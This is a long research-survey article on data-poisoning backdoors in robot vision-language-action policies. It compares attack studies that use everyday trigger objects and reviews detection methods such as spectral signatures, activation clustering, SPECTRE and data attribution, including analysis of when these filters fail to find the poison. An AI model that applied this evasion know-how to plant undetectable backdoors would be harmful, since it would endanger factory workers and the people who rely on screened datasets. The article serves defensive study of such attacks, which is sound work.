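In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) compared attacks on four VLA models at the 1% poisoning level, with five poisoned demonstrations per suite. GoBA reached its goal in 8% of triggered rollouts on OpenVLA and in 13% to 17% on the other three models. Their own attack, in which the adversary also controls training, reached its goal in 75% to 80%. Unpoisoned policies never did the attacker's task, even with the object in view.

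Huang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, GoBA, against their own. On one model, OpenVLA-OFT, they trained GoBA from the base weights but started their own attack from a policy that had already learned the clean tasks. The GoBA policies completed 82% of clean tasks on that model, while published results for unpoisoned ones average 97%. A robot that has learned its ordinary tasks poorly is unlikely to do the attacker's task well. Still, 8% to 17% is not far below the 23% that Zhou and colleagues measured themselves, which makes it credible that an attacker who poisons 1% of the data and has no control over training usually can't get a robot to finish a new task.

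In the same comparison, GoBA still stopped the robot from doing its original task in 73% to 94% of triggered rollouts. Unpoisoned policies failed 32% of the time on OpenVLA and 6% to 9% on the other models. In the rollouts that Huang and colleagues broke down into stages, the arm nearly always moved to the trigger object. On OpenVLA-OFT, about half of all rollouts then failed between lifting the object and letting go of it. Five demonstrations were enough to teach the policy to go for the object but not to complete the rest of the task reliably, and an arm that consistently grabs the wrong object is already a serious problem in a factory.

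Data contributors could also exceed the GoBA figures. Much of the rival attack's advantage came from fitting the object's appearance to the particular model, and a contributor who knows which public model the victim will fine-tune might be able to do the same.

Huang and colleagues also tested their attack on a real robot arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup stood on the table, the robot put the cup on a plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72 of 80. Without the cup, it completed the original task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned policy. The attacker again controlled training, so this doesn't show that uploading two poisoned demonstrations to a public dataset would have the same effect.

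Percentages make these studies look more different than they are. Five poisoned episodes were 10% of the data for Zhang and colleagues and 1% for Huang and colleagues. With five, Zhang and colleagues' robot dropped a screw nine times out of ten, while Huang and colleagues' robot rarely completed the planted pick-and-place. The difference in dataset size must explain part of this gap, but so must the difference in planted behaviour. Letting go of an object is a single action that the policy already knows, and Zhang and colleagues needed it in one task rather than ten. The attacks that need the fewest poisoned episodes are therefore likely to be simple ones aimed at a single task. None of these studies tested an object trigger in a large dataset.

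### What a detector has to find

Someone who screens a dataset for backdoors like these is looking for about five episodes among 50 or 500, so spot checks are a poor way to find them. A reviewer who watches three randomly chosen episodes has a 28% chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode in a dataset of 50 and a 3% chance in a dataset of 500, and would still have to recognise it.

The motions in those episodes look competent. In GoBA, a person steers the arm smoothly to a box and sets the box down in a sensible place. Filters for jerky movement, missing frames or joint-limit violations would miss both this and the dropped screws. Checking whether movements match the instructions, as in *AIRoA MoMa*, is more likely to catch the poisoned episodes, but it would also flag honest operators' mistakes.

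Like the motions, the trigger objects are ordinary. They include a mug, a packet of cookies, a popcorn container, a kitchen knife and things that lie around in a workshop. In GoBA and BEAT, the robot picks up the trigger object, so anyone who watches a poisoned episode closely can see which object is involved. In the industrial study, the trigger lay off to one side and the robot never touched it. A reviewer could notice the dropped screw, mark the episode as a failed attempt and overlook the object at the edge of the table. Only a comparison across episodes would show that the same object repeatedly appears with the same mistake.

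## Do poisoned images leave a statistical trace in the trained network?

Training a network on poisoned data already involves a comparison across examples, and whatever the network learns about the trigger object should affect its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for an input. A defender who has the dataset can therefore train a network on it, poison included, and use the activations to work out which examples are poisoned. The two standard ways of doing this, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018. Researchers developed both for image classifiers, which sort images under labels. (Robot demonstrations have no such labels, so a defender has to adapt the methods first.)

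### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker follows the *BadNets* approach, putting a coloured pixel on pictures of planes and labelling them as birds. The images labelled "bird" then form two groups, a large one of real birds and a small one of planes. The network gives both groups the same label, but for different reasons, so it should represent them differently. The method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) describe in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* uses this difference to find the planes:

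1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For every image with a given label, record the representation *R*(*x*), the vector of numbers that a late layer computes.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one, which centres the data on zero.
4. Find the top singular vector *v* of the centred data. This is the direction in which the vectors vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on *v*, that is, ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)².
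6. Remove the images with the highest scores. If ε is the largest share of the label's images that could plausibly be poisoned, remove the top 1.5ε.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on the remaining images.

A small group of images can determine *v*, the direction found in step 4, if their vectors lie far enough from the rest. Let *d* be the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)*d*² along the line between these averages. If this added variance is much larger than the variance within each group, *v* points roughly from the clean images to the poisoned ones. The poisoned images are in the minority, so they lie further from the overall average and get higher scores.

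Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this to work. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be less than one half. The condition is

*d*² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the averages of the clean and poisoned images are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, some cut-off score has less than a share ε of the clean images above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned images below it. That distance is about 11σ if 5% of the label's images are poisoned and 24.5σ if 1% are. A smaller share of poisoned images must lie further from the clean ones to add the same amount of variance, so this method has most trouble with an attacker who needs only a few examples.

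The proof covers groups of any shape with limited variance, so its condition is stricter than real data usually require. Tran and colleagues' published statistics for two attacks imply gaps of only about 4σ and 6σ, at a poisoning level where the condition requires about 8σ. The filter still worked very well at that level.

These experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The triggers were single pixels and small shapes edited into the image. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, equal to 5% or 10% of its clean images. Before filtering, the networks assigned the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images containing the trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 runs in the main results. It missed at most 7 images in the runs with 500 poisoned images and at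 most 57 in the runs with 250. After retraining, the attack success rate in all 16 runs was within one percentage point of the rate expected from a network trained on clean data.

With 250 poisoned images, the filtering procedure discards 375 images from each of the ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. Losing them hardly matters for a large photo collection.

The calculation has to be run on the trained representation. When Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, because ordinary images differ from each other in far more than one pixel. To check whether variety within a label would hide the poison, they also merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added images of cars with the trigger to it. The filter removed all the poisoned cars in all eight runs.

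### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start from the same idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, but divide each label's images into groups instead of ranking them. They use independent component analysis to reduce the activations of the last hidden layer, which can number in the thousands, to ten dimensions. The *k*-means algorithm then splits the images into two clusters, assigning each image to the cluster whose average is nearest.

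Because *k*-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean label, the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three methods for this.

- **Relative size.** If 15% of a label is poisoned, the split should be about 85/15, whereas clean labels tend to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that there really are two groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison.
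- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and has it classify the images in that cluster. Clean images should mostly get the label they came with. Poisoned planes labelled as birds should mostly come back as planes.

Reclassification worked best. It scores a cluster by dividing the number of its images that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. In ten tests, poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones at least 3.5. The measures that need less computation gave overlapping values for clean and poisoned labels. The images of one clean label split 30/70 between clusters, and those of a poisoned label split 29/71. Two poisoned labels had silhouette scores of 0.09 and 0.10, below the highest score for a clean label, 0.11.

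The clustering was almost perfect. On handwritten digits with 10% of each label poisoned, it assigned 99.97% of images to the correct group, compared with 59% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature, or on US traffic signs, where the trigger was an image of a Post-it note edited onto stop signs. The traffic-sign tests used poison shares of 15% and 33% because the network didn't learn the backdoor at 10% or below. Merging several digits or many kinds of warning sign into one label made almost no difference to the results.

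A reviewer can also inspect the images in a suspicious cluster. Chen and colleagues displayed them as a mosaic of thumbnails, which for the traffic signs showed dozens of stop signs with Post-its, all labelled as speed limits. A mosaic would be especially useful for a physical trigger, since a person who would overlook a mug in one image may notice it in fifty images side by side.

Both methods assume that poisoned images make up less than half of the images with a given label. They may also rely on more than the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned images are easy to separate because they still resemble their original class. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign would stand out from the real speed limit signs even without its Post-it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this "dirty-label" poisoning. In "clean-label" poisoning,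 the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, so if Chen and colleagues are right, it should leave a weaker trace.

### Results with real objects

Wenger and colleagues ran the original authors' code for both methods on their face-recognition networks, using the six objects that had worked well as triggers. They poisoned a quarter of the training photographs. The table gives the average share of poisoned photographs that each method found. The last column gives the correlation between a network's activations for photographs with the object and its activations for photographs without it.

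| Object | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Correlation with clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 0.33 |
| Tattoo (outline) | 43% | 54% | 0.69 |
| Tattoo (filled in) | 44% | 48% | 0.74 |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0.48 |

Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, so it was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one, which is worse than flagging at random. Wenger and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for spectral signatures. Without one, a detection rate of 41% to 45% doesn't show that the method can tell poisoned photographs from clean ones, since discarding 43% of all photographs at random would also catch about 43% of the poisoned ones.

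A filter that finds nearly half of the poison may still provide no protection. When Wenger and colleagues discarded the photographs flagged by spectral signatures and retrained the networks, the attack success rate fell by less than 2% because enough poison remained. The training set had about 428 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones. Removing 43% of the poisoned photographs left about 80, or at least 16% of the remaining data, and Wenger and colleagues had already found that 15% to 25% was enough for a highly effective attack.

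### Are real objects harder to detect?

Wenger and colleagues think that the methods failed because the triggers were real objects, which "may already reside in the feature space of clean images". A network that has seen many faces may already represent things like sunglasses, so a photograph with sunglasses doesn't stand out the way one with a strange digital pattern would. They support this with the correlations in the table and similar ones from an earlier layer, which together range from 0.33 to 0.86. If they are right, mugs and cardboard boxes used as triggers would be hard to detect for the same reason.

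The correlations are weak evidence for this. Wenger and colleagues give no figure for a digital trigger in the same network, so we can't tell whether 0.33 or even 0.86 is unusually high. All the figures also come from a single network, whose backdoor responded to sunglasses. The other five objects weren't triggers for that network, so their high correlations show only that its activations didn't change much when someone wore a sticker or a bandana. Sunglasses, the actual trigger, had the lowest correlation in both layers. By Wenger and colleagues' reasoning, they should have been fairly easy to detect, but their detection rates were about the same as those for the other objects.

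A simpler explanation is that too many of the photographs under one label were poisoned. Each of the ten volunteers had about 43 clean training photographs, and all of the roughly 143 poisoned photographs were labeled as the same target person. About 77% of the photographs under that person's name were therefore poisoned, but both methods assume that fewer than half are.

This reverses the spectral score. The overall average is now closer to the poisoned group, at 0.23*d* from the average poisoned vector and 0.77*d* from the average clean one. The squared distance is about 11 times larger for the clean group, so clean photographs tend to score higher and the filter discards them first. Clustering has the same problem if the defender assumes the smaller cluster is the poison. That would fit the finding that clean photographs were flagged more often than poisoned ones.

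Detection can fail in the same way with a digital trigger. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. If poisoned images make up a share *p* of the dataset and the target label's clean images a share *q*, then *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the images with that label are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images for each of its ten labels, so at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, about 9%, 33% and 50% of the target label's images are poisoned.

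At the 1% and 5% poisoning rates, clustering found 92% and 96% of the poisoned images. At 10% it found none, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The cause may be a safeguard in Tamang's software, which ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of a label's images. Spectral signatures have no such safeguard but also failed at 10%. At the 1% rate, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This fell to 81% at the 5% rate and 54.5% at the 10% rate, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tamang doesn't explain the drop. It probably happens because, when half of a label's images are poisoned, their overall average lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both get similar scores.

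In a set of chest X-rays with only two labels, poisoned images made up just 28% of the target label at a 10% poisoning rate, and clustering found more than 99% of them. Poison at the same rate can therefore be easy or impossible to detect, depending on how many clean examples share its label.

Wenger and colleagues' training method may also have weakened the trace. Spectral signatures depend on training to amplify the network's response to the trigger, but the team retrained only the last two layers, so the earlier ones could not learn anything about it. The correlation for the sunglasses fell from 0.60 in the last convolutional layer, which the team left unchanged, to 0.33 in the last fully connected layer. This drop, the largest for any of the six objects, suggests that even this limited training had begun to set the trigger apart.

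Wenger and colleagues may still be right about real objects. Their experiment shows that both methods can fail badly on a small dataset with many poisoned photographs, but it can't separate the effect of real objects from that of so much poison. A better test would use a real object and a digital pattern as triggers in the same network, with poisoned images making up well under half of the images with the target label.

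The face photographs were unsuitable for such a test. Keeping the poison below half of the target's photographs would have limited the attacker to about 43 poisoned images, or 9% of the data, and most of the triggers needed more. The smaller dataset of household objects would have been a better choice, but Wenger and colleagues tested the detection methods only on faces. On the household objects, the attack worked about 90% of the time at a poisoning rate just above 5%. At that rate, only about a third of the images with the target label are poisoned.

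### Later methods

The best-known successor to spectral signatures is designed to handle small amounts of poison. The original method examines only the direction in which a label's images vary most, and in real data that direction may be unrelated to the trigger. Pictures of birds, for example, might vary most between birds in flight and birds on the ground. If this variation is larger than the variance the poison adds, the filter discards unusual birds and keeps the poisoned images of planes.

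Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the original filter often fails. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, 125 poisoned images were enough for a 63% attack success rate, but the filter failed with about 64 to 256 poisoned images. In that range, it removed clean images and left the poison, so the retrained network had a stronger backdoor than one trained without filtering. With 512 or more poisoned images, the filter removed the backdoor completely.

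SPECTRE rescales the data before it searches for outliers. It first reduces the representation to fewer dimensions, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together. It then estimates the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which a small share of bad data can't distort much. Using these estimates, it "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. Natural differences such as flight no longer dominate, and any large variation that remains probably comes from the poison.

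The poison may be spread over several directions, so SPECTRE doesn't score images by the top one alone. Its score for a whitened vector *h* is

*hᵀQh* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(Σ − *I*) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue, *I* is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The number α sets how strongly the score favours directions with a lot of variation. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. When the label contained 500 poisoned images, equal to 10% of its clean images, filtering with this value left none of the poisoned images in the data. Weighting all directions equally left 3, and using only the top direction left 118.

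In the single-pixel experiment, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every level of poisoning. But the defender has to supply an estimate of ε, and the method can fail completely if the number of dimensions is poorly chosen, though Hayase and colleagues provide an algorithm for choosing it. Robust statistics also treat the majority as clean, so SPECTRE would not have solved the problem with the face photographs. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE independently and found that it worked well on some image datasets and poorly on others.

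More recent work mostly adjusts or combines the original methods. Tamang averaged the results of spectral signatures and clustering into one score. The combined score did better than spectral signatures alone at the lower poisoning rates, but Tamang didn't establish that it beats clustering alone. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the combined score and both individual filters failed. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for networks that several parties train jointly, still uses spectral signatures to pick out suspicious examples before further processing.

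Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether researchers had simply been using poor settings for spectral signatures. They studied models that process software code, where the triggers were snippets of code, and varied the number of singular vectors, the model that supplies the representations and the share of data removed. Other settings worked better than the usual ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time after filtering with better ones.

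A defender would have trouble finding those better settings. Le and colleagues found none that worked best everywhere, although there were patterns for low and high poisoning rates. They distinguish low rates from high ones by comparing the model's performance on clean and triggered test data, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered data. They also found that the share of poison a filter removes is only weakly related to how well the attack works after retraining. Likewise, removing over 40% of the poison in the face experiment changed almost nothing. Reports of detection rates should therefore include the attack success rate after retraining.

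False alarms are a problem even in clean data. Tamang ran clustering on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in five training runs that differed only in random seed. It flagged nothing in three runs, but about 1,700 and 1,500 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang suspects the cause is natural groupings within a label, such as near-duplicate pictures, which any method that searches for an unusual subgroup can wrongly flag as poison. Repeating the training with several seeds and checking whether the same images are flagged each time would be an easy precaution.

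A dataset that passes these filters may still be poisoned. Attack studies, including *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* by Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), *Checkerboard* (2026) and *Temporal Poisoning* by Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), describe digital triggers that such filters often or always miss.

The newer methods have not been tested on the harder problem of real objects. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE only on digital triggers, Tamang used a white square, and Le and colleagues worked with code. SPECTRE would be the obvious one to test next, because it works best with small amounts of poison and with natural variation, both of which are likely when the trigger is an ordinary object.

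One obstacle is a shortage of suitable photographs. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) points out that collecting many images with a real trigger object in view takes a lot of time and labour. It also describes physical backdoors as different enough "to resist all defenses targeting digital trigger backdoors", a broader claim than the face experiment can support. Its solution to the shortage is to search existing collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear alongside the things a network has to classify, then relabel some of those images to create a backdoor. With thousands of clean images per label, researchers could keep the poisoned share small and test whether backdoors triggered by real objects are harder to detect than those triggered by digital patterns.

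## Can the same tests find poisoned robot demonstrations?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for outliers among examples with the same label, but robot demonstrations have no such labels. At every step, the policy learns to output a movement, which is a list of numbers. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model that represents each action of a two-armed robot with 20 numbers, which give the position, rotation and opening of both grippers. The model predicts 30 actions at a time, so the training target for a single frame has 600 numbers, and hardly any two frames share a target.

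OpenVLA has something like labels because it turns movements into discrete tokens, whereas the other three models that Huang and colleagues attacked output continuous actions. But each token covers only a narrow range of one number, such as the gripper's sideways motion, so frames with the same token may have nothing else in common.

Frames are also far from independent. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and all the frames in an episode usually share a room, a camera and an operator. Most of a poisoned episode may also be clean. Zhang and colleagues altered only the segment in which the arm was supposed to drop something and kept the rest of the recording.

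### How a short segment dilutes the poison

Suppose a dataset has 500 demonstrations of 200 frames each, and five of the demonstrations contain 30 altered frames each. The attacker has poisoned 1% of the demonstrations but only 150 of the 100,000 frames, or 0.15%.

The spectral method is guaranteed to work if the clean and poisoned averages are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the poisoned share. That distance is 24.5σ at a poisoned share of 1% but about 63σ at 0.15%, so the guarantee is unlikely to apply to these demonstrations. The method could still work on them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

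Ordinary variation between episodes makes this worse. One episode recorded in unusual light contributes 200 unusually lit frames, more than all the altered frames combined. If the light shifts the network's activations as far as the trigger does, the direction of greatest variation will probably reflect the light rather than the trigger.

A defender could instead average the vectors in each episode and look for unusual episodes. The poisoned share is then 1% again, but only 15% of a poisoned episode is altered, so the gap between the averages shrinks to 15% of its former size. If the frames in an episode varied independently, averaging would also shrink the spread by a factor of √200, and an original gap of about 12σ would be enough. If they all deviated in the same way, the spread wouldn't shrink and the original gap would have to be 163σ. Averaging lowers the required gap only if an episode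 contains the equivalent of at least seven independent frames.

Action chunks help the defender a little. If a model predicts 30 actions at a time, its training targets include the altered movement from 29 frames before the movement begins. This nearly doubles the number of affected frames and lowers the sufficient gap to about 45σ.

### Substitutes for labels

Dividing the frames into smaller groups raises the share of altered frames in the groups that contain poison. The table continues the example under these assumptions: there are ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each, as in a LIBERO suite; lifting takes 40 frames per episode and opening the gripper normally takes ten; and the altered frames show the gripper opening during the lift.

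| Frames compared | Altered share | Sufficient gap |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 0.15% | 63σ |
| One task, with one poisoned episode | 0.3% | 45σ |
| One task, with all five poisoned episodes | 1.5% | 20σ |
| Lifting in that task | 7.5% | 9σ |
| Gripper opening, in all tasks | 2.9% | 14σ |

**Grouping by task** is easy because the written instruction identifies the task. It works best against an attacker who poisons only one task. But the frames of a single task show the arm reaching, grasping and carrying, and these phases may differ from each other more than poisoned frames differ from clean ones. Clustering might then separate the phases instead of the poisoned frames.

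**Grouping by skill segment** removes most of that variation, because it compares lifts only with other lifts. A dropped screw should then be much easier to find, but this depends on how the defender divides the episodes. Software that starts a new segment whenever the gripper opens would group the drop with thousands of ordinary releases. The defender should therefore also check the order of segments, because a release in the wrong place is itself suspicious.

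**Grouping by similar actions** comes closest to restoring the labels. If the gripper opens in some frames because the screw has reached its container, and in others because a mug is on the table, the network produces the same output for two different reasons, and both methods rely on that difference. Grouping by action would be less useful against GoBA, in which the robot reaches for, lifts and puts down the wrong object. These are normal movements, so the poisoned frames would be scattered over many groups.

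*Stop-and-Go* (2020) tried a simple version of action grouping on a self-driving controller, dividing its data into acceleration and deceleration. Neither spectral signatures nor clustering could separate 800 triggered samples from 80,000 genuine ones. The silhouette score, which is high when data form two distinct clusters, was 0.75 for poisoned data and 0.74 for genuine data. Genuine driving data already formed two clear clusters, so a high score was not a sign of poisoning. However, the trigger was a combination of plausible speeds and distances, so this result is weak evidence about triggers that are foreign objects in camera images.

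Clustering can also fail when actions are discrete. *TrojDRL* (2019) tested it on an agent that played the video game Breakout, using only samples with the attacker's chosen action. Clustering failed even when a tenth of the samples contained the trigger. *TrojDRL* attributes this to the very small number of poisoned examples in training.

### Tests on poisoned control data

No published study appears to have used either method to screen a dataset of robot demonstrations in which the trigger was a real object. *BAFFLE* (2022) reports the closest test on a whole dataset. It studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards, and used three simulated walking or hopping robots and a simulated car. The attacker replaced 10% of the data, and the defender pooled all the samples without dividing them into classes.

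On average, only 5% to 19% of the samples that either method flagged on the three robots were poisoned. Flagging samples at random would give about 10%. These robots learned from sensor readings and had no camera, so the trigger could not be an object.

The car did have a camera, and its trigger was a white patch in the image. How well clustering worked depended on the training algorithm. With three of the nine algorithms, clustering found at least 91% of the poisoned samples and flagged few clean ones. With three others, it found none. With behavioural cloning, the usual way to train a robot from demonstrations, it found all of them, but nearly half of the samples it flagged were clean. Clustering can therefore sometimes work without labels, at least for a conspicuous patch at a high poisoning rate. A defender could also train several kinds of model on the same data and compare which samples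 clustering flags for each.

*ATAAT* (2026), an attack study, tested an adapted form of activation clustering on OpenVLA, a modern robot model, in the LIBERO simulator. The default trigger was a yellow sticky note, and 5% of the training samples were poisoned, or one to three demonstrations per task. Clustering reduced the attack success rate from 83.5% to 27.1%, but it also flagged 18.4% of clean samples, which *ATAAT* attributes to natural variation between robot trajectories. If that rate applied to whole demonstrations, screening 495 clean ones would produce about 91 false alarms.

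This result is encouraging but hard to interpret. *ATAAT* gives no detection rate for the poisoned demonstrations and doesn't make clear whether clustering filtered the training data or blocked actions while the robot was running. The poisoned images also contained an invisible digital change, so clustering may have detected that change rather than the note.

Tests on models of program code offer some further evidence that spectral signatures can work without image classes. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted the method to code. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested it on a code-completion model with 350 million parameters, and discarding 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poisoned data for every attack but one. Removing half may not be enough, because in the robot example it would leave two or three poisoned episodes.

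### Comparing actions in similar scenes

Other screening methods don't need labels, but researchers developed most of them to remove clumsy or unhelpful demonstrations and have tested them only on those.

A defender can check whether the robot acts differently in scenes that look almost the same. For each frame, the defender finds the most similar frames in other demonstrations of the task and compares the recorded actions. In a GoBA demonstration, the arm heads for the box when the arms in most similar scenes head for the soup.

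When choosing a frame's nearest neighbours, the defender should take only one frame from each of the other demonstrations. Otherwise a poisoned frame's nearest neighbours will be the frames just before and after it, which show the same planted behaviour. If five demonstrations are poisoned, including the frame's own, at most four of its 11 neighbours can be poisoned, so at least seven must be clean.

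A similar method for images compares examples with their nearest neighbours. It found over 99% of the poisoned examples in two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). Those attacks aimed to get particular images misclassified and used no trigger, so the figure is not a detection rate for backdoors. Nobody seems to have tested the method on backdoored robot demonstrations.

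Comparing frames with similar ones from clean demonstrations would probably work best on the first few frames after the arm departs from its normal path. Later, the arm is somewhere no clean demonstration has been, so there is nothing similar to compare it with. A pool of community datasets has this problem from the start, because few of its scenes closely resemble each other.

People also do the same task in different ways. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used demonstrations of a robot tucking a bin into place, two thirds by sliding it and one third by picking it up. A comparison of actions could flag the pick-up demonstrations, but those were the valuable ones. When the team changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, a policy trained on all the data kept trying to slide it and failed every time. A filter that favoured predictable demonstrations didn't fix this, because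 it scored the more varied pick-up movements as low quality. Unusual demonstrations therefore need human review before anyone deletes them.

### Screening the movements

Current data pipelines already check how the robot moves. Liang and colleagues prepared about 2.5 million episodes for CogACT2 and removed sudden jumps in speed or rotation, recording gaps of a second or more, long motionless stretches and unnecessary returns to the starting position.

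These checks would probably catch crudely poisoned demonstrations. For their trigger-word experiment, Bühler and Schutera made poisoned episodes that repeated a single still image and a single target position for the length of a normal episode. A filter for motionless stretches should remove most of that data. None of these checks would catch the dropped screws, since opening a gripper doesn't change the arm's speed or rotation.

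More general outlier tests have had mixed results. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found that one such test on robot actions flagged 96% to 98% of cases for some planted backdoors but only 1% to 18% for others. None of these backdoors was triggered by a real object.

A defender with a few dozen trusted demonstrations can compare the images as well. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a system called FIDeL that does this while a robot is working, but the same comparison could screen contributed recordings. It works as follows:

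1. A vision network converts patches of the trusted images into vectors and stores their average and spread at each stage of the task.
2. The system matches the patches of a new image to the stored ones and measures how far they differ.
3. If enough patches exceed a threshold set from other trusted demonstrations, a vision-language model decides whether the difference is harmless or a failure.

On a set of ten household and industrial tasks, an anomalous example scored higher than a normal one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate soldering task, the figure was 87%. These tests involved failures such as spilled cups and dropped tools, not backdoors.

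The last step would be counterproductive in a backdoor search, because a trigger can look like a stray object that has no effect on the current task. Rolland and colleagues give extra screws in the workspace as an example of a harmless anomaly, which is sensible for a monitor meant to prevent unnecessary stops. An auditor should instead keep the list of "harmless" differences and check whether the same object repeatedly appears with the same unusual action.

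### Checking the action against the instruction

A vision-language model can also check whether the robot in a demonstration followed its instruction. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection at run time, shows a GoBA attack on a real robot. The robot is told to put a carrot in a pot, but when an eggplant is in view, it picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace. This would fail the check because the carrot never reaches the pot, even if nobody suspected the eggplant.

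That is an easier question than whether anything in the picture looks odd, which a vision-language model usually got wrong for Liao and colleagues' poisoned road images. However, neither study measured how many poisoned demonstrations an instruction check would find.

This check, like the automated one in *AIRoA MoMa*, would miss planted behaviour that fits the instruction, such as setting a glass down too close to the edge of a table. False alarms from honest mistakes matter more in a community pool than in a curated dataset, where someone has already removed the failed attempts.

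The check has to come before any rewriting of instructions. A model that writes new descriptions for community data might describe the carrot episode as "move the knife to the centre", which would remove the mismatch from the dataset. The new description might also weaken the backdoor, since the policy would learn to move the knife when told to, but this is not a reliable defence.

### Tracing behaviour back to demonstrations

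Data attribution estimates which training examples were responsible for something the policy did. The direct method is to remove a demonstration, retrain the policy and see what changes, but doing this for every demonstration would take far too much computation. Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a demonstration without retraining.

CUPID applies this to whole demonstrations. The defender runs the trained policy several times and records whether each rollout succeeds. CUPID then estimates, for every action in a rollout and every step of a demonstration, how much more likely the action would become if that step counted slightly more in training. The influence of a demonstration is

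average over rollouts of (*R*/*T*) × (sum of these estimates)

Here *R* is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and *T* is the number of steps. A demonstration scores badly if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely.

One of the experiments by Agia and colleagues closely resembles a backdoor. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. In the training data, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. The policy partly learned to follow the colour instead of the rule, so against a white background it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44% of rollouts, while a policy retrained on demonstrations filtered by CUPID succeeded in 84%. A competing method, trained to distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked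 book instead of the background.

However, the white background was present in every test rollout, whereas a backdoor's trigger is normally absent. Ordinary rollouts therefore contain no planted failures for CUPID to trace, so attribution is better suited to investigating an incident than to screening new data. If an arm drops a screw for no apparent reason, its owner could use attribution to look for the demonstrations that most increased the gripper's chance of opening at that moment, then check whether they share an object. It would make sense to score short segments separately, because the 170 clean frames of a poisoned episode could hide the effect of the 30 altered ones.

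CUPID also scores demonstrations one at a time, without accounting for how they interact. If five poisoned episodes teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may change very little, so their individual scores could understate the group's effect.

Computation used to be another obstacle. Agia and colleagues estimated that analyzing a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and they used small models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to VLA models with billions of parameters and cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. In simulation, a model trained on the half of 2,500 demonstrations that ATHENA ranked highest did about as well as one trained on all of them. Like CUPID, ATHENA has been tested only on how useful demonstrations are. It would now take fairly little computation to add a few poisoned episodes to such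 a dataset and check where they rank, with and without triggered rollouts.

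## Can the trigger be reconstructed from the trained model?

A factory that downloads a policy's weights without the demonstrations has no data to screen, but it can search the model itself. Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, usually uses gradient descent to find a change to clean images that makes the model misbehave. If a suspiciously small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor, and the change gives a rough idea of what activates it. The search doesn't depend on how the backdoor got there, so it could also find one planted by a training provider or by someone who tampered with the weights.

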